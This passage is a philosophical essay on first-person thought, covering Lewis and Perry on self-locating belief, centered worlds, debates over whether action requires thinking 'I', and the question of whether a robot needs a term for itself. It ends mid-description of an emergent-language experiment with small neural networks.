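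Suppose one of the trees reasons as Descartes did. It can doubt the existence of any hillside the birds describe, but it can't doubt that there is such a place as here, so it concludes that here is not a hillside, although it is growing on one. According to Ismael, Descartes saw that we can keep track of ourselves without knowing what we are, and mistakenly inferred that we have no nature beyond what we know in this way.

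The diagnosis doesn't prove that Edith is a body. Ismael thinks a self is a connected stream of mental states, and is a thing in roughly the way a river is. She allows that such a stream could branch, and that "I" might then have no single object to refer to. One can reject that theory and still accept what she says about Descartes.

### Could "I" have several meanings?

*The polysemy of "I"* (2026) challenges the assumption that one person's first-person thoughts are all about one stable object. A polysemous word has several related meanings, as "book" can mean a bound object or the text printed in it. The paper proposes that "I" may refer to a body, an agent, or the bearer of a thought or perception, among other things. It argues that these do not form a unity, so we can't assume that a single self underlies them all. It analyses the different uses in terms of mental files, which, according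 to one theory of thought, are where a person stores information about a particular thing.

A patient with thought insertion might say, "There are thoughts in my mind that I am not thinking." This makes good sense if "my" refers to a bearer of experience and "I" to an agent, which seems to support the idea that the two words can refer to different things. It makes equally good sense if both words refer to the patient and "thinking" means producing a thought. The same choice arises when a driver at a petrol station points to his car and says "I'm empty". "I" may refer to the car, but he could go on "and I'm late for work", so it seems simpler to say that "I" refers to the driver and "empty" means having an empty tank.

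Words with several related meanings often make counting ambiguous. Three copies of *Middlemarch* are three books in one sense and one book in another. But there is one person in Edith's hospital bed whether we count bodies, agents or bearers of experience. This suggests that "person" has a single meaning, but it isn't decisive, because the counts would agree in any ordinary case even if the word had several.

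Edith's reasoning is better evidence. She thinks "I am cold", then "I can reach the blanket", and pulls it up. If the first "I" referred to a bearer of experience and the second to an agent, she would apparently need a further belief that the two go together, but she doesn't seem to need one. A defender of the proposal could say that keeping everything in one file replaces that belief, but then the file serves much the same purpose as a single reference would.

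The views differ about a person whose introspection and bodily sensations come from two different human beings. For Evans, her "I" refers to nothing. If "I" is polysemous, "I have a headache" could be true of one of them and "My legs are crossed" true of the other, which seems more sensible. In Edith's case, the one who feels cold, the one who reaches for the blanket and the one whose body is in the bed are all Edith, so a single rule that makes her "I" refer to Edith covers every thought she has there.

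## What does a first-person thought add to a complete description?

Suppose Edith has read the whole file and believes all of it. The next day she finds out who she is and thinks, "I am Edith Marlow, and I inspect bridges." By the rule for "I", this thought is about Edith. But she already believed the line in the file saying that Edith Marlow inspects bridges, and that was about her too. What does she have now that she lacked the day before?

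The two best-known answers, from David Lewis and John Perry, both date from 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both reject the same simple theory of belief. On that theory, to believe something is just to stand in a certain relation to a proposition, and a proposition can't be true for one person and false for another in the same world. Lewis changed the account of what people believe, while Perry kept the propositions and added an account of how people believe them.

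### Lewis: to believe is to place oneself

Lewis begins with a man who believes that cyanoacrylate glue dissolves in acetone. The glue dissolves in some possible worlds and not in others, and the man believes he lives in a world where it does. So he ascribes to himself the property of living in such a world. We can redescribe any ordinary belief this way without losing anything, because each proposition corresponds to exactly one property of this kind.

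If anyone in a world has one of these properties, everyone in that world has it. Most properties aren't shared in this way, and Lewis saw no reason people shouldn't ascribe those to themselves too. When Lingens works out where he is, he ascribes to himself the property of being in aisle five on floor six, which hardly anybody else in his world has. Edith now ascribes to herself the property of being Edith Marlow.

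We can state the theory more exactly with centered worlds. We left out times when we used these for Lingens, but in full a centered world is a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ of a world, a time and an individual. The property F corresponds to the set

{⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ : *i* has F at *t* in *w*}

and every set of triples corresponds to a property. A belief is true for a person at a time if the triple of her world, that time and herself belongs to the set. The set for the belief about glue includes either all of a world's triples or none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contents of this shape "boring" and the rest "interesting".

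Jason Turner shows how this separates two beliefs that are easy to confuse. When David Hume believes that he himself is Hume, he ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which only he has. When he believes that Hume is Hume, he ascribes to himself the property of being such that Hume is identical with Hume, which everybody has.

The theory also covers desires. If one dancer wants to lead and her partner wants to follow, they favour the same possible worlds but want different properties for themselves. Some desires are harder for the theory to explain. Turner describes a man, Sadsack, who wishes he didn't exist. The theory implies that he wants the property of not existing, which nothing could have, yet what he wants seems possible.

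Holton (2005) points out that Lewis makes two separate changes. Lewis takes properties to be the contents of beliefs, and he takes self-ascription to be the basic relation between a believer and a content. For Edith, the second change matters more. A clerk in the registry can think about the property of being Edith Marlow and correctly deny that he has it, so the property is not first-person. Edith's gain is that she ascribes it to herself. Since Lewis treats self-ascription as basic, he doesn't explain how she thinks of herself as herself. To explain that, we still need something like Evans's channels of information or Ismael's trees.

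### Perry: the same belief in a new state

On Perry's theory, Edith may not have come to believe a new proposition. She had already learned from the file that Edith Marlow inspects bridges, and "I inspect bridges" expresses the same proposition when she thinks it. But she has entered a new belief state, a condition of her mind that, together with her situation, determines which proposition she believes. It works like one of Kaplan's characters. Anyone in the state that goes with "I inspect bridges" believes a proposition about himself or herself. If the clerk were in that state, he would falsely believe that he inspects bridges.

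If Perry had seen his reflection in the supermarket and thought "That man is making a mess", he would have believed the same proposition as when he later thought "I am making a mess". Only the belief state he expressed with "I" explains why he stopped looking for another shopper and straightened the sack in his own cart.

### Hume and Heimson

Perry's best test case involves two people who seem to think the same thing. In 1775 Hume sits in his study and thinks, "I wrote the *Treatise*." A man called Heimson, who is a bit crazy and believes that he is Hume, sits in his own study and thinks the same words. We can make Heimson's inner life as much like Hume's as we please, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. So they can't both be believing the same ordinary proposition, because it would be true for both of them or for neither.

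| Theory | What Hume and Heimson share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A content: both ascribe to themselves the property of having written the *Treatise* | Only Hume has the property |
| Perry | A belief state, the one that goes with "I wrote the *Treatise*" | Hume believes that Hume wrote it, and Heimson believes that Heimson did |

The two theories are closer than they look. Suppose we treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. A belief state is then a function *f* that takes an individual *i* and a time *t* to a set of worlds, *f*(*i*, *t*). We can turn it into a set of centered worlds:

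{⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ : *w* belongs to *f*(*i*, *t*)}

For "I wrote the *Treatise*", this is exactly the set that corresponds to having written the *Treatise*. We can also recover *f* from the set. So each theory can represent everything in the other, and they differ mainly in which part they call "what Heimson believes".

One reason to side with Lewis is the idea that two people whose heads are exactly alike must believe the same things. Sebastián (2022) reports in *Conscious Perception in Favour of Essential Indexicality* that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this idea and deny that Hume's and Heimson's beliefs have the same content. Ordinary speech doesn't decide the matter. We might say that Heimson believes just what Hume believed, that he wrote the *Treatise*. But we would also say that the people who agree with Hume are those who think Hume wrote it.

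### How many bits does Edith lack?

Centered worlds give us a way to measure what someone learns when she finds out who she is. An ordinary fact rules out whole worlds, while learning who she is can rule out positions within a world. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose there are *N* possible worlds with *k* positions in each, all equally likely. To find her position, a person needs

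log₂(*N* × *k*) = log₂ *N* + log₂ *k* bits.

A complete description of the world supplies the first part and leaves log₂ *k* bits. Lewis's two gods each know everything about their world except which god they are, so each lacks log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If Edith were one of eight women with amnesia and did not know which of their eight files was hers, she would lack 3 bits. If she could be anyone on Earth, she would lack about 33, which is also the number of evenly splitting properties her compilers needed to single her out. The figures match because "Which of these people do we mean?" and "Which of these people am I?" have the same number of possible answers.

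Suppose somebody sends a 1 to the god on the tallest mountain and a 0 to the god on the coldest, and both gods know the plan. The god who receives the 1 can now tell that he lives on the tallest mountain. Both gods already knew the third-person truth that the god on the tallest mountain receives a 1. The digit helps him because it reached him and not the other god.

### The length of an address

The computer scientist Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses bits of this kind to judge theories in physics. He prefers shorter theories, and measures a theory's length by that of a computer program that would generate the universe it describes. But this measure on its own favours some absurd theories.

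If we write the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), we get an endless string that begins 11011100101…. Every finite sequence of binary digits appears somewhere in this string. If a sufficiently detailed digital film could record the history of our universe, the string would contain that film. A very short program can print the string, but we can't use it as a theory of everything to predict anything unless we know where in the string to look. Writing down that location would take about as many digits as the film itself.

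Hutter's remedy is to count the length of the address as well. Let *q* be a program that generates a universe, and let *s* be a program that extracts one observer's observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, we should choose the one with the smallest

Length(*q*) + Length(*s*).

The endless string has a tiny *q* but an enormous *s*. For the universe that astronomers describe, the address is short. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Either way, the address adds less than one per cent. So when astronomers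 stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the universe, the address grew very little compared with what they gained in simplicity and accuracy.

Hutter calls a theory complete only if it includes the observer's location, and he calls such a theory subjective. But the location is given by a third-person description that anyone could read, such as "person 4,471,902 on the third planet of this star". Edith identifies that location as her own by comparing the program's output with what she has seen.

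That comparison would not help the two gods if nothing in their experience so far distinguished them. The address of either god would then fit the observations of both. If "tallest" took fewer bits to write than "coldest", each god following the rule would conclude that he lived on the tallest mountain, and one of them would be wrong. The rule therefore can't supply the one bit the gods lack, though a bit or two hardly matters when choosing between theories of physics.

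### What are the odds of being one of them?

When we said that each god lacks one bit, we assumed that he should think the two mountains equally likely. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that no odds are rationally required in a case like this.

Most of our uncertainty about where or when we are is uncertainty about which possible world we are in. If Edith wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, she is wondering whether she is in a world where she woke at seven or one where she woke at eight. Somebody else could ask when Edith woke, and facts about how long people sleep would help answer the question. Adlam describes such uncertainty as only superficially about oneself.

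Suppose scientists copy a sleeping woman twice and destroy the original. They dye the left-hand copy's hair blue and the right-hand copy's green. Each copy wakes knowing all this, but she can't see her hair or tell which side she is on. The only question left is "Is my hair blue?", and nobody else can ask it about her without first saying which copy they mean. If one of the dyes made the eyes sting, a third person could ask whether the copy with sore eyes had blue hair, but that would be an ordinary question about dyes.

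Adlam first considers bets. In most gambling, we can test which odds win the most money. The copies think alike, so they will all place the same bet, and we can work out in advance which of them will win. Suppose there are five copies, with the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They spend a year in comas, each receiving food in proportion to her number, and when they wake each bets on what her number is. If they want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. But if they care more about copies who weigh more, they may do better to bet on 10. In general, if *cᵢ* is how much they care about the winnings of copy *i*, they should bet as if the probability of being copy *i* were

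*pᵢ* = *cᵢ* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₅).

So the probabilities only restate how much the bettors care about each copy, and reason doesn't dictate that.

Some cosmologists face a version of this problem. According to some theories, the universe contains a great many brains that form by chance, last for a moment, and have experiences just like yours. If you were betting on whether you were one of them, you might reasonably ignore what those brains would win, because they will vanish before they can collect it.

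Adlam rejects the idea that the copies should give each possibility equal odds simply because they have no reason to favour either. She argues that equal odds usually work because they match some physical process. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor without looking, we can treat every angle as equally likely, but not if they aim at the cracks. No process places the woman in one copy or the other. Builes has defended equal odds on the ground that neither position is simpler or explains more. Adlam thinks this shows only that no reason could bear on the question, not that the reasons balance. She adds that we could just as well divide the probability equally between kilograms as between people.

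A drawback of Adlam's view is that it implies that a copy who was 99 per cent sure her hair was blue would be no less reasonable than one who was undecided, even though her twin would be just as sure and wrong. Equal odds would at least keep the two copies' combined error small, on the usual ways of scoring it. But this counts each copy's error equally, and Adlam would say that doing so is also a choice about whom to care about.

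Even if she is right, we can still count the possibilities. Whatever odds a god gives, the answer to one yes-or-no question would tell him which god he is. With *k* candidates, no series of such questions is guaranteed to identify the right one in fewer than log₂ *k* answers. Her argument also has little effect on Edith's case, because the nurse, too, can ask whether the woman in that bed is Edith Marlow, and the ambulance records are evidence about the answer.

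### Is this only Hesperus again?

Lewis and Perry both thought that the simple theory of belief had to change. Michael Devitt, Ofra Magidor, and Cappelen and Dever are among those who disagree. They argue that whatever explains Hammurabi's beliefs about Venus will also explain why a shopper looks for Clark Kent while walking past Superman, and so should explain Perry's sugar example too.

Stokke (2022), in *De Se Thinking and Modes of Presentation*, works out how such an explanation might go. What a person believes is a pair, made up of an ordinary proposition and a mode of presentation, which is a way of thinking of the thing the proposition is about. The mode makes no difference to whether the belief is true. If we call the god on the tallest mountain Zeus, he believes

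⟨Zeus is on the tallest mountain, thinking of Zeus as "Zeus"⟩

but he doesn't believe

⟨Zeus is on the tallest mountain, thinking of Zeus as "I"⟩.

Both pairs contain the same proposition, and it is true for everyone in his world. Magidor is willing to grant that one mode is first-personal and especially important for action, but she denies that this requires a new account of belief.

No third-person sentence would help Zeus the way "Clark Kent is Superman" would help the Superman shopper. A defender of the objection can accept this, because the lack of such a sentence shows that the mode "I" has no third-person equivalent, but doesn't show that Zeus lacks a proposition.

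The mode "I" needs some unusual features. Stokke says that it can't contain any third-person description and that it must guarantee that whoever uses it is thinking of himself. In Stokke's example, Heimson is shopping in the same supermarket as Hume when a clerk announces that Hume is not the one making a mess. Heimson thinks, "Good, I'm not the one making a mess." His thought is true because Heimson himself isn't making a mess, and it would have been true even if Hume had been making one.

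With these features added, the proposal is very close to Perry's. Hume and Heimson share a mode but believe different propositions. The main difference is that Stokke counts the mode as part of what each man believes.

Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, accepts the comparison with Superman but argues that first-person belief is still special. In Ninan's example, a bear is chasing Al while he is hiking with Betty, and both want it to leave. Al believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up. Betty can't have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as Al's and would also move her to roll up. She could believe "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave", or think of him as "you" or "the man in the red hat", but none of these beliefs would give her a reason to roll up. "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave" would give her one, but when she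 thinks it, it is about Betty and might be false even if Al's belief is true.

Names don't raise this difficulty. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira, so he has a reason to go. If Diane also wants to visit Mark Twain's grave but believes only that Samuel Clemens's grave is in Elmira, she may stay at home. But she can also believe what she would express with "Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira", and that belief is true in the same circumstances as Carl's and motivates her in the same way.

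Ninan offers this contrast as a plausible hypothesis about a great many first-person beliefs. It seems to follow from the guarantee that Stokke built into the mode "I". For a belief to move Betty as Al's moves him, she has to think of someone as "I", and then she is thinking of Betty. Carl and Diane can share both a way of thinking and the person they think about. Al and Betty can share one or the other, but not both. So first-person beliefs can be a distinct kind even if the simple theory's propositions need no revision. (Some philosophers doubt that people need first-person thoughts in order to act at all, but the contrast doesn't depend on that.)

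### Hearing a sound on the left

Sebastián argues from conscious experience that some contents can't be ordinary propositions. Suppose Berit hears a sound coming from her left. John, somewhere else, has an experience exactly like hers, but he is hallucinating.

1. Two people can have experiences that feel exactly the same to them.
2. If two experiences feel exactly the same, they present the same content.
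3. Berit's experience is accurate and John's is not.
4. So one content is true for Berit and false for John, although they live in the same world.

That content has to be something like the property of having a sound on one's left, or the matching set of centered worlds. It can't be the proposition that there is a sound on Berit's left, because John's experience has nothing to do with Berit.

Cappelen and Dever answer a similar argument by saying that the two experiences share only a property, and that a property is neither true nor false. Sebastián objects that John's experience is accurate only if John himself has the property, not merely if somebody does. The experience must therefore ascribe the property to its own subject, as Lewis said belief does.

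Cappelen and Dever also describe a woman, Maeve, whose brain receives signals from a camera attached to someone else, Brigid. They say Maeve's experience represents what is around Brigid, so perception needn't be about the perceiver. Sebastián finds it more plausible that Maeve's experience misrepresents what is around Maeve. If tinted glasses make a red object look green, the red object causes the experience, but the experience represents something green. Which description of Maeve is right depends on what makes an experience represent one thing rather than another, which philosophers disagree about.

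The argument has the advantage of not needing examples about madmen or gods. Its weakest point is step 2. A follower of Perry can say that Berit and John share a way of representing the world, but that her experience represents a sound on Berit's left and his represents a sound on John's left. Sebastián doesn't claim to rule out this reply. He argues that many current theories of perception include step 2 for independent reasons, and that anyone who holds one of these theories should accept that some contents are true for one person and false for another.

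## Does acting require thinking of oneself as "I"?

Ninan's example of the hikers Al and Betty comes from a shorter one that Perry published in 1977. In Perry's version, a bear attacks John while he is walking with David. Both men believe that a bear is attacking John, and both want him to survive, but John curls into a ball and David runs for help.

We usually explain what people do by what they believe and want. But third-person lists of the two men's beliefs and desires may match, and then they can't explain why one man curled up and the other ran. A natural explanation is that John believed "A bear is attacking me" and David did not. Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that no explanation of an action is complete unless it mentions a first-person thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* calls this claim Necessity.

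Ninan points out that we can predict what John will do without knowing anything special about John. We rely on a generalization, that anyone with the same beliefs and desires would be moved to do the same, other things being equal. Suppose we write the generalization with a name:

Anyone who wants the bear to leave, and believes that it will leave if John curls up, will be moved to curl up.

David is a counterexample. If we replace "John" with "he himself", David no longer meets the condition and the generalization looks true again. (Ninan adds that Necessity, even if true, would tell us little about the contents of first-person beliefs. Perhaps every explanation of an action also needs a belief with an "if" in it, but that wouldn't tell us what the contents of such beliefs are.)

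### Actions that only one person can perform

The best-known opponents of Necessity are Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who attacked it in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). Their main example, to which Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, return, is a man called François who ducks under a table just as somebody is about to shoot him. They explain what he did without using "I":

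- François believes that somebody is about to shoot François.
- He wants the bullet to miss François.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, it will miss.
- So François ducks under the table.

Suppose a woman called Anais has the same beliefs and desire as François but doesn't duck. Cappelen and Dever explain this by a difference in what the two are able to do. On their model, we form many third-person intentions, such as the intention that François duck, and each of us has an inventory of actions we can perform. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's, so only he acts on the intention, though both have it. Similarly, only John can perform the action "John curls up".

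They offer this as one way action could work, not as a theory of human action. The claim that acting requires thinking of oneself as "I" covers all possible actions, so one exception would refute it. Their clearest exception is a god whose intentions take effect directly. When this god intends that there be a beer on the table, there is one. He has no hand to guide, so he doesn't need to know where he is.

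Cappelen and Dever suggest that even a lesser deity could act without knowing her own limits. They imagine Semiramis, who can put a beer on the table merely by intending it but can't put a biscuit on the sideboard. She could intend both and succeed only with the beer. Or a course of electric shocks could have stopped her from forming intentions about biscuits, without giving her any beliefs about what she can do.

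Their human example is less convincing. Jeeve Stobs, a chief executive too distracted to notice where he is, has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one. Stobs gets his beer, but fetching it looks like the assistants' action. Similarly, if a farmer wants rain and a neighbour who can read his mind seeds the clouds, the farmer hasn't made it rain. The god's case avoids this problem because nobody else acts in it.

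It also helps explain how one of Lewis's two gods can throw manna from the tallest mountain without knowing that he is the one up there. Perhaps he just intends that manna fall from the tallest mountain, and it falls. If the god on the coldest mountain intended the same thing, his intention would have no effect. Each god would then see the manna fall as he intended, and neither could tell whose intention had caused it.

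### Would it work for an amnesiac?

Ninan objects that two people could never both perform the action "François ducks". We also recognize actions that people share, such as ducking, and Anais is as able to duck as François. So her abilities don't explain why she stays upright. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the intention was for François to duck, and Anais would not carry it out by ducking herself.

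That reply explains the single case but not what similar cases have in common. If the gunman turned to Anais, she would duck for what seems to be the same reason, but their explanation would have to cite a different belief, desire and action. They might try a rule for everyone: for any person *x*, if *x* wants the bullet to miss *x*, and believes that it will miss if *x* ducks, then *x* ducks. But this is Quine's pattern again, and a man who mistook his reflection for a stranger could meet the condition and shout a warning instead of ducking.

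Stephan Torre objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that having an ability isn't enough. Suppose Anais has a magical power to perform "François ducks" but has no idea that she has it. It seems unlikely that she would use it. According to Torre, she needs to believe that this action is available to her.

Cappelen and Dever say that an agent acts when he "notices" a match between an intention and his inventory. If noticing a match means recognizing that he himself can perform the action, their model contains a first-person thought. If the matching happens without this recognition, the model makes a strange prediction about Edith. Suppose she reads in the file that Edith Marlow will fall ill unless she takes a white pill at six. Being kind, she wants Edith Marlow to stay well. "Edith Marlow takes a pill" is in her inventory, so the model predicts that she will reach for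 the bottle at six. But she has no idea that she is the patient, so she would really call the nurse.

Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since they never claimed that people work in this way. Their gods are a good reason to reject Necessity as a claim about every possible agent. But human beings seem to need more than third-person attitudes and the ability to carry them out. In *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, Prosser (2015) uses a regress to argue that indexical states are essential for common kinds of action. One such regress might start with Edith reaching for a cup. She may know where the cup is relative to the lamp, and where the lamp is relative to the door, but she can't reach for the cup until she knows where one of these things is relative to herself. A god who could move cups by intending it would not need to know this.

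José Luis Bermúdez argues that the explanation of François's ducking is incomplete, because François could have all the attitudes it lists and still not duck if he didn't believe that he was François. Critics reply that no explanation is complete by this standard, since he might also be paralysed or weak-willed. That is a fair objection to the standard, but François's ignorance of who he is differs from paralysis because he could overcome it just by being told "You are François".

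A sceptic will say that people who don't know that Clark Kent is Superman have the same sort of ignorance. Morgan (2023) explains the sceptic's view with an odd category, mammals native to Wyoming or France. They are all warm-blooded, but only because all mammals are. Similarly, on the sceptic's view, first-person thoughts have in common only what all thoughts have in common.

Morgan had argued in an earlier paper that thinking of oneself as "I" makes a further difference to action. Clarke (2023), in *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism*, reports Morgan's evidence, including bodily responses. If a woman thinks "A bear is after me", her nervous system is ready for flight, and she simply intends to run. If she thinks about a threatened person who merely happens to be her, she may intend that this person be safe and pursue that goal indirectly.

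### Millikan's inner name

Some sceptics accept all this but still deny that first-person thoughts are indexical. Ruth Millikan, the best known of them, argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* that we do need a special way of thinking about ourselves in order to act, but that it is special because of its role in the mind, not because it follows a rule like the one for the word "I".

Millikan's main argument concerns what it takes to understand an indexical. Suppose you receive a postcard that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome." The word "I" doesn't tell you who is leaving, so you have to find out some other way, such as from Alvin's signature on the card. In Millikan's thoughts about herself, "I" always stands for her, as a name would, so she doesn't have to check whose mind it is in.

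She writes this inner name as "@RM" and calls it active because it is connected with her abilities. It names a person she knows how to move directly. She may also have an ordinary name for herself, "Ruth Millikan", that lacks this connection. If she had amnesia, she could learn that a bear was approaching Ruth Millikan and stay where she was.

This gives a simple account of Edith and the pill. Edith believes that Edith Marlow needs the pill, but she doesn't yet believe it under her active name. It also gives Millikan an answer to Bermúdez, who needs François to have all the attitudes in the explanation while believing that he isn't the person they are about. If those attitudes contain François's active name, he would have to believe that he isn't himself.

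In the revised version of her essay, Millikan goes further and suspects that we often don't represent ourselves at all. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, since the dance never concerns any other hive or sun. Sight may work the same way. It shows Edith how far away the cup is, and because it only shows distances from her, it needs no part that stands for her. Her intentions don't have to specify who will carry them out either, because they can't guide anybody else. People talking to themselves also leave out the subject, as in "And now to bed."

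### Why do we say "I"?

Morgan thinks that a theory of inner names doesn't explain why we usually express these special thoughts with "I", which is an indexical. According to philosophical legend, Charles de Gaulle was an exception, and only ever referred to himself as "de Gaulle". But Morgan holds that he had to rely on knowing that he was de Gaulle to do this, whereas a person who says "I" doesn't rely on any such knowledge of an identity. So "I" expresses the thought directly. A simple explanation would be that the thought gets its reference by the same sort of rule as the word does, which would make the thought indexical too.

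Clarke replies that de Gaulle needed less knowledge than Morgan supposes. To say "Churchill is lazy", he had to know that Churchill was called "Churchill". Similarly, to say "de Gaulle is hungry", he had to know what he himself was called, which is a fact about a name rather than an identity between two things. But to use "I" properly, he would have to know that he was the speaker, and this does look like knowledge of an identity. So Morgan's test seems to give the wrong result for both "de Gaulle" and "I".

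The second half of this reply is weaker than the first. De Gaulle might just as well need to know "I am speaking", which, like "I am called de Gaulle", is not an identity. But the first half is enough to challenge Morgan, because if names also pass his test, the test doesn't show a special link between first-person thought and "I".

Clarke agrees that there is a special link but explains it differently. A woman might say "I am bored" under the delusion that somebody else is speaking. She would then have told her listeners that she is bored, although she may not think so, and in that sense she wouldn't know what she had said. So nobody uses "I" competently unless she takes herself to be the speaker. We can explain this by the rule for the word and the way people know what they are doing when they speak. The explanation works whether the woman's way of thinking of herself refers to her by a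 rule or as a name, as long as it refers to her. This seems right, so the way we talk can't settle how we think of ourselves.

### Leaving the classroom

Echeverri's *Putting I-Thoughts to Work* bases its case for an indexical self-concept on what the concept does. Santiago Echeverri recalls a teacher who shouted "Please, leave the room!" The people present included Laura, who had good grades; Paul, the teacher's nephew; and Echeverri himself, who was struggling with history. Echeverri thought "He is talking to me" and decided to go.

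Channels of the kind Evans described normally give each of us information only about ourselves, but we also learn about ourselves from sources that can give us information about anybody, such as mirrors and other people's remarks. Echeverri holds that the self-concept brings together information about oneself from both kinds of source, so that one can reason with it. He then asks which rule for the concept's reference would best explain how it does this.

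He relies on the idea that an explanation should be neither too vague nor too specific. If a bus killed Johnny, it is too vague to say that an object hit him, because a pillow is an object. It is too specific to say that a bus travelling at the speed of light hit him, because a much slower one would have done. Echeverri thinks that the name theory fails in both ways:

- If the concept is just a name that stands for Santiago, the explanation is too vague. Santiago could think "He is talking to Santiago" without knowing that he is Santiago, and he would stay in his seat.
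- If we add Millikan's connection with action, the explanation is too specific. Santiago could think "He is talking to me" and stay to defy the teacher, or merely wonder when the man would stop bullying him.

Under the indexical rule, each use of the concept "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. Echeverri argues that this rule has the right level of detail, because leaving, staying and wondering all presuppose that the person Santiago thought about is the person doing the thinking.

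The second complaint seems unfair to Millikan. She connects the inner name with abilities as well as dispositions, and a person who is able to leave a room needn't feel any urge to. What Santiago does will depend on what else he wants, as it does on any theory. Echeverri anticipates a reply like this and answers that first-person thoughts combine in reasoning before they lead to action, but thoughts containing names also combine in reasoning.

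It is also unclear how much the indexical rule explains. Edith correctly applied such a rule to her own recorded voice without realizing whose it was. So a follower of Echeverri must also explain how the self-concept connects with the rest of the mind, which was the subject of Millikan's theory.

### An agent who can't think "I"

Edith's amnesia left her able to think "I have a scar." What could she do if she lost first-person thought altogether? Hirsch (2026), in *Selves in Doubt*, calls a being that lacks the capacity to use the first-person pronoun "I-blind". He argues that such a being could not be fully rational or acquire normal knowledge of the physical world. In *The First-Person Pronoun (1)* (2026), a chapter of the book, he distinguishes I-blindness from what Shoemaker called self-blindness, a failure to recognize one's own mental states.

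An I-blind Edith could probably still do a good deal. If there were a glass of water in front of her, she could see it and drink it. Perry has pointed out that the connections between a person's eyes and arms ensure that whoever sees the glass is also the one who reaches for it, so Edith needn't think about who that is. She could pull her hand away from a hot pan for the same reason.

She would first have trouble with information that could be about anybody. Suppose she reads in a letter that Edith Marlow is to inspect a bridge on Thursday at ten. She can believe this, and she can predict that Edith Marlow will be late if she doesn't leave by nine, but these beliefs don't make her leave. She couldn't plan for next week either, if planning means working out what she herself will need. This fits Hirsch's claim that intentions, plans and actions at a normal human level need first-person belief.

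He thinks that her knowledge would suffer too. She would have trouble with other indexicals and with words such as "that", and she would lack awareness of her own mental states. If the bridge looked bent, we would normally consider whether it was bent or our eyes were at fault. It is hard to see how she could consider the second possibility if she couldn't think about how things looked to her.

If a surgeon connected the name "Edith Marlow" to Edith's limbs and senses, so that the letter did make her leave, Millikan would presumably say that she now had an active name and was no longer I-blind in any way that mattered. Hirsch holds that genuine first-person thought requires a language with the rule for "I", and that we speak only metaphorically when we attribute such thoughts to creatures without language. On his view, the operation might get her to the bridge without giving her any first-person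 thoughts.

It would then be less clear how the lack of them limited her. A dog that runs from a bear is acting, whether or not it has a thought about itself, so Hirsch's requirement can't be a condition on all action. And if the new connections let Edith plan and keep appointments as well as anybody, it is hard to maintain that she needed the word "I" for those either. The case for I-blindness as a serious handicap is strongest if it means losing the whole function that "I" serves in thought, however a mind carries it out.

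### Building a robot that needs "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Jenann Ismael and the philosopher John Pollock approach the question by asking what we would have to put into a robot for it to reason about as wide a range of problems as a person can.

They begin with time. To plan its moves, a chess program must distinguish the present position from later ones, but it can do this with present-tense sentences such as "The position is B", without a term for the present time. But a robot that reasons about how long things take does need terms for times, and to act it must also keep track of which time is the present one. Its designers can't give it a description for this, because a description such as "noon on 3 June 2025" fits only one moment, and the robot would need a different one at the next. So it needs a term like "now", which picks out the present without describing it.

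Ismael and Pollock hold that a robot in a complex and unpredictable world will also need a non-descriptive term for itself. Part of the reason is that robots with the same program and the same records may need to act differently. If a factory builds a thousand such robots, and their records include the fact that robot 417 has a low battery, robot 417 should go and charge while the other 999 carry on working. No description in the shared program could let each robot identify itself, just as no single description could pick out every present moment.

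The factory could solve the problem in two ways. It could give each robot its own serial number and connect that number to the robot's wheels and sensors. The number would then be an active name of Millikan's kind. Or it could put one symbol, ME, in the shared program and wire each robot to connect that symbol to its own wheels and sensors. ME looks more like an indexical, because it stands for a different robot in each machine. Yet the two kinds of robot could behave identically.

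Millikan and Echeverri have a similar disagreement about whether the self-concept is an indexical. One objection to Echeverri's theory is that an indexical changes its reference from one context to another, while all my uses of my self-concept refer to me. Echeverri answers that other people have the same concept, and that when they use it, it refers to them. Millikan considers this possibility and argues that only a mind reader would need a rule that covered everyone's uses. In the factory, an engineer who studies the shared program needs to know that ME stands for whichever robot is running it. Robot 417 doesn't need to know this, since in its own reasoning ME always stands for 417. So Ismael and Pollock give good reason to think that such a robot needs a special term for itself, but not that the term must be an indexical.

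They also argue that "I" can't refer to a body or any part of one, and that the robot's reasoning would work just as well if its "I" referred to nothing. The robot would then falsely believe "I exist", and they suggest that the same may be true of us. But robot 417 succeeds in recharging because the battery it thinks of as its own is the one in robot 417. The simplest explanation is that its "I" refers to robot 417, and we would need a strong argument to reject that.

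Much simpler systems can treat something as their own without any such term. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small neural networks on a cooperative game. Each network had a private state with three possible values, which it received only at the first of ten steps. To score well, it had to act correctly on both its own state and its partner's. At each step it could send one of six symbols or stay silent. The symbols had no meanings at the start, and none of them stood for "I".

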